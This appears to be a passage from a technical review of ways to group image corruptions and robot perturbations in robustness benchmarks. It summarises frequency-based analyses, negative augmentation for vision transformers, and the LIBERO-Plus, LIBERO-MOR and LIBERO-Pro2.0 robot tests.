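Grouping corruptions by cause is also a poor way to predict whether training on one corruption will make a network robust to others in the same group. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur was not enough to make a network robust to other kinds. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed a grouping that better predicts when robustness transfers between corruptions.

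Any image is a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies carry broad differences, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and the high frequencies carry fine detail. Yin and colleagues subtracted each original image from its corrupted version and measured which frequencies the difference contained. Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, but it counts as a high-frequency corruption because natural images have little energy at high frequencies, so the noise is largest there relative to the image. Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency.

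Yin and colleagues then trained the same convolutional network in several ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one version on pictures with added Gaussian noise, and another with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations, after removing its brightness and contrast changes. The table gives accuracy on a selection of the 15 corruptions, averaged over severities.

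| Corruption | Family | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | Noise | 68% | 92% | 78% |
| Glass blur | Blur | 57% | 80% | 76% |
| Motion blur | Blur | 81% | 77% | 85% |
| Snow | Weather | 85% | 88% | 89% |
| Fog | Weather | 90% | 72% | 95% |
| JPEG | Digital | 80% | 91% | 81% |
| Contrast | Digital | 82% | 57% | 95% |

Training with noise improved accuracy on some corruptions in the blur, weather and digital families and reduced it on others. Frequency explains much of this. Noise training made the network rely less on fine, high-frequency detail and more on broad, low-frequency differences, which fog and low contrast weaken. Putting a filter in front of the network that removes fine detail had a similar effect. Accuracy on glass blur rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on contrast changes fell from 82% to 69%. Motion blur is an exception,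 because it removes fine detail but noise training still slightly reduced accuracy on it.

These gains and losses nearly cancel in the mCE. With the ordinary network as the baseline, the noise-trained network has an mCE of 98%, although its average accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. The mCE averages the ratios of the two networks' error rates on each corruption, so the increase in error on fog from 10% to 28%, a ratio of 2.8, outweighs the decrease on shot noise from 32% to 8%, a ratio of 0.24.

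#### Where frequency fails to predict

Yin and colleagues also tried the reverse by training a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. This lowered accuracy from 96% to 91% in the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% in the heaviest, so matching fog's frequencies was not enough to prepare the network for fog. The researchers suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural pictures have most of their energy in the low ones. Another likely reason is that the frequency measure records how much changes, but not how the change relates to the scene. Fog fades the contrast between a dog and the lawn, while random noise adds blotches unrelated to either.

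AutoAugment gave the best overall result, with an mCE of 64%, and improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. The lesson was to vary the training images widely instead of targeting one part of the spectrum.

#### Frequency in vision-language models

Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, apply the idea to VLMs, where the relevant frequencies may depend on the question. They take the map of how strongly the words of the question attend to each part of the image and calculate *W*(*ω*), the share of its energy in each frequency band *ω*. They compare this with *F*(*ω*), the energy that a corruption adds or removes in that band:

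predicted sensitivity = Σ *W*(*ω*) *F*(*ω*)

If a question has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on low, middle and high frequencies, a corruption with energies of 10, 2 and 1 in those bands scores 6.7, while one with energies of 1, 2 and 10 scores 2.2, even though their total energy is the same. Longer prompts spread the weights over more bands. In the 8-billion-parameter models tested, adding a polite instruction to read the question carefully reduced the variance of the corruption's effect on the right answer's log-probability by 70–81%.

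Bucarelli and colleagues dispute the common view that high-frequency noise is the hardest corruption. In three of their four experiments, high-frequency noise had the smallest effect, and the highest band received only 3–5% of the attention energy. They note that much of what others call high frequency falls into their middle bands, so their result does not directly contradict the earlier work. On one of the two datasets, their attention map has only 12 × 16 cells, so it can't show whether the encoder used finer detail inside a cell. Because *F* grows with the overall strength of a corruption, strength alone may explain part of the formula's success.

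### Pictures that a model should not recognize

The training methods so far assume that the object stays recognizable, so the network's prediction should stay the same. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead used images damaged in ways that should stop the network from making its original prediction.

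Qin and colleagues cut photographs into squares, then shuffled the squares, rotated each one in place, or covered the centre of the picture with squares from its border. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, correctly classified 84.1% of intact ImageNet photographs and 57.8% of those cut into 144 squares, each 32 pixels wide, and shuffled. Qin and colleagues say that people can't recognize most such pictures, and treat human accuracy as close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing. That estimate may be too low for some of the pictures, since the people tested by Burgert and colleagues kept three quarters of their accuracy with 36 pieces and 16 answer options.

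Each 32-pixel square contains four whole patches of the transformer's grid. With 24-pixel squares, which cut across those patches, accuracy fell to 32.9%. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that the resilience comes partly from how the network divides the picture. However, smaller squares also make the task harder by themselves.

Qin and colleagues consider high accuracy on these pictures a weakness, although most tests would count it as robustness. In a second experiment that supports their view, they trained a transformer only on shuffled pictures and tested it on intact ones. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 79.1%, 5 points below the normal network's, but it fell 17 points behind on ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons, paintings and other renditions. The features that survive shuffling therefore work well enough on familiar photographs but transfer badly to unfamiliar images.

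Their remedy uses the damaged pictures as *negative* examples:

total loss = ordinary loss on intact pictures + *λ* × loss on damaged pictures

where *λ* sets the weight of the second term. In one version, the target for a damaged picture is the same probability for every class, so the network learns to treat it as unrecognizable. In another, the network learns to make its answers to the damaged and the intact picture as different as possible.

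A ViT-B/16 trained on the standard ImageNet set with rotated squares and the first version improved from 50.8% to 52.4% on ImageNet-C and from 20.3% to 21.4% on ImageNet-R. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose slightly, from 77.6% to 78.2%. The gain on ImageNet-C was 0.8 points with shuffled squares, the second version and about ten times as much pretraining data. This gain is probably real, because four repeated runs differed very little.

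The gains are small, even though the training succeeded in reducing accuracy on the damaged pictures almost to chance. Perhaps the surviving features cause only a small share of the errors on corrupted images. The network may also have learned to detect the artificial edges between squares and suppress its usual prediction when they are present, without processing intact pictures very differently. Its processing did change somewhat, since its accuracy at naming the texture in pictures with conflicting shape and texture fell from 71.7% to 66.5%.

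### What changes around a robot

A robot acts on more than an image, so recent robot benchmarks also group perturbations of the scene, the instruction and the robot itself. Three of these benchmarks build on LIBERO, a simulated test in which a robot arm does household tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Several models already succeed in more than 95% of attempts on the original test.

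Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *LIBERO-Plus*, varying seven factors one at a time. The averages below are calculated from their results for the individual models.

| Factor | Average loss in success rate (points) | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62.1 | 19.1–90.9 |
| Robot's starting position | 60.1 | 44.9–87.6 |
| Sensor noise | 39.8 | 9.7–70.3 |
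| Object layout | 29.7 | 15.2–60.9 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 6.0–72.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25.3 | 14.0–49.7 |
| Background texture | 23.1 | 2.8–64.6 |

Models are by far the most vulnerable to changes in camera viewpoint and starting position, although nobody can say whether a given camera shift is as strong as a given change in lighting. Developers can use the ranking to see which variations they should probably include in the training data.

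Rewording the instructions reduced success only slightly, but much of this apparent robustness came from the models ignoring the instructions. To check whether the models understood the language, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger models, did about as well as before on one of the four task sets and clearly worse only on the set with long tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often carried out the original task.

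The models relied on their cameras. When black frames replaced all images, the success rate fell to nearly zero, though part of the drop may have occurred because the frames were unfamiliar. When only the external camera's images were black, three models with a second camera on the wrist still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts. This helps explain why these models performed well under changes in lighting.

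Object layout was too broad a category. Adding distracting objects hardly affected several models, but moving the target object made them perform much worse. Averaging the two results would hide that these models had apparently learned where the object usually was.

### Where the perturbation enters

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, group 22 perturbations by their point of entry: vision, language, the robot's sense of its own position (*proprioception*), the execution of its actions, and the environment. They tested seven models at three severities, with 13,200 perturbed attempts per model. The models kept the following shares of their clean success rates on average:

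| Point of entry | Number of perturbations | Success retained |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 2 | 73.8% |
| Action | 3 | 60.8% |
| Language | 4 | 56.4% |
| Vision | 10 | 55.4% |
| Proprioception | 3 | 54.0% |

This grouping can direct an engineer to the part of the system that needs work. If delayed commands cause the failures, for instance, a better camera won't help. But the averages hide much larger differences within each group. OpenVLA-OFT kept about 65% of its success under most of the language perturbations, but 0.4% when the instruction also contained irrelevant clauses. UniVLA kept between 57.6% and 64.8% under image noise, brightness changes and camera shake, but 2.3% under motion blur, so "weak in vision" would be a poor description of it.

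The overall score also depends on how many perturbations each group contains. The vision group has ten of the 22, so it makes up 45% of the score. Averaging over the five groups instead of all 22 perturbations makes little difference here, raising the score from 57.8% to 60.1%.

Even a simple rule, such as grouping corruptions by their point of entry, leaves doubtful cases. Chen and colleagues reserve the environment group for changes to the simulated scene and the vision group for changes to the camera's output. But their list of settings shows that brightness, shadows, camera shake and camera position, which they put in the vision group, are changes to the scene.

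### The main target and the moment of change

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) groups 42 perturbations into six categories: task conditions, environment, observation, execution, robot and language. It classifies each perturbation by its main target and notes that the effects overlap. It also separates the 22 static changes, made before the robot starts, from the 20 runtime changes, made while it is working.

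How perturbations are assigned to categories can change which weakness a model appears to have. A camera in the wrong place from the start belongs to the observation category, but one that moves during the task belongs to the environment category. The robot model π0.5 has its lowest runtime score in environment, at 58.1%, and scores 86.6% in observation. Moving the mid-task camera shift to the observation category would raise the environment score to 79.0% and lower the observation score to 72.5%. Task conditions would then have the lowest score, at 60.5%, even though the model's behaviour had not changed.

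Separating runtime changes from static ones makes it possible to test whether seeing a change helps or hurts a model, which the other benchmarks can't do. In one experiment, the robot received outdated images for a while after a runtime change, so it could not see what had happened. When the camera moved, four of five models succeeded more often with the outdated images than with live ones. π0.5, for example, had a success rate of 38.8% with the outdated images and 16.3% with the live ones. The same four models also did better when the outdated images hid a new obstacle in their path. The live images apparently did more harm than the missing information would have done, as the heavily blurred images did in the driving test by He and colleagues.

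Testing perturbations one at a time may also miss what happens when they occur together. Five models coped fairly well with a tighter opening for the object and well with a change in its colour, with success rates from 69.6% to 99.2%. When both changes were made at once, all five models' success rates fell to between 9.2% and 12.9%. If the two changes had caused failures independently, OpenVLA-OFT would have succeeded about 66% of the time. But the benchmark has eight test tasks, and every model scored close to one in eight, so the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible instead of exposing a weakness in the models.

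### What each grouping can diagnose

| Grouping | What it can help to find out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent cause | Which real conditions lead to errors | Opposite effects within a family, as with fog and snow |
| Spatial frequency | Whether training on one corruption will help with another | How the damage relates to the content of the image |
| Factor in the scene | Which variation the training data lack | Whether a stable model is ignoring the factor |
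| Point of entry | Which sensor, input or control signal needs work | What kind of damage in that channel does the harm |
| Main target and timing | Whether a change is harder to handle before or during a task | Weaknesses that depend on how one assigns a perturbation |
| Channel, information, structure | Whether the output depends on having an image, on its detail or on its layout | Changes of viewpoint, and damage to other inputs |

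Grouping by visual cue, such as shape or texture, answers yet another question, namely what a classifier recognizes objects by.

None of the three robot benchmarks uses the levels that He and colleagues proposed. *LIBERO-Plus* came out before their May 2026 paper, and the other two, both from the second half of 2026, don't cite it. This is only weak evidence that other groups haven't adopted the levels, because three benchmarks from one field are a small sample and the paper is recent.

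The three levels would also fit these benchmarks badly. Moving the camera was the most damaging change in the tests by Fei and colleagues, but it belongs to none of the levels because the image is still complete, sharp and correctly ordered. Conversely, none of the regular visual perturbations in these benchmarks shuffles the image, because no real camera does that.

The idea behind the channel level carries over to inputs other than images. Chen and colleagues removed the robot's reading of its own position at their highest severity. Three of the seven models kept at most 7% of their success, while the other four did about as well as under milder interference with the same reading. These results show which models depend on this input and which can largely do without it, a difference that isn't visible in the 54.0% average for proprioception.
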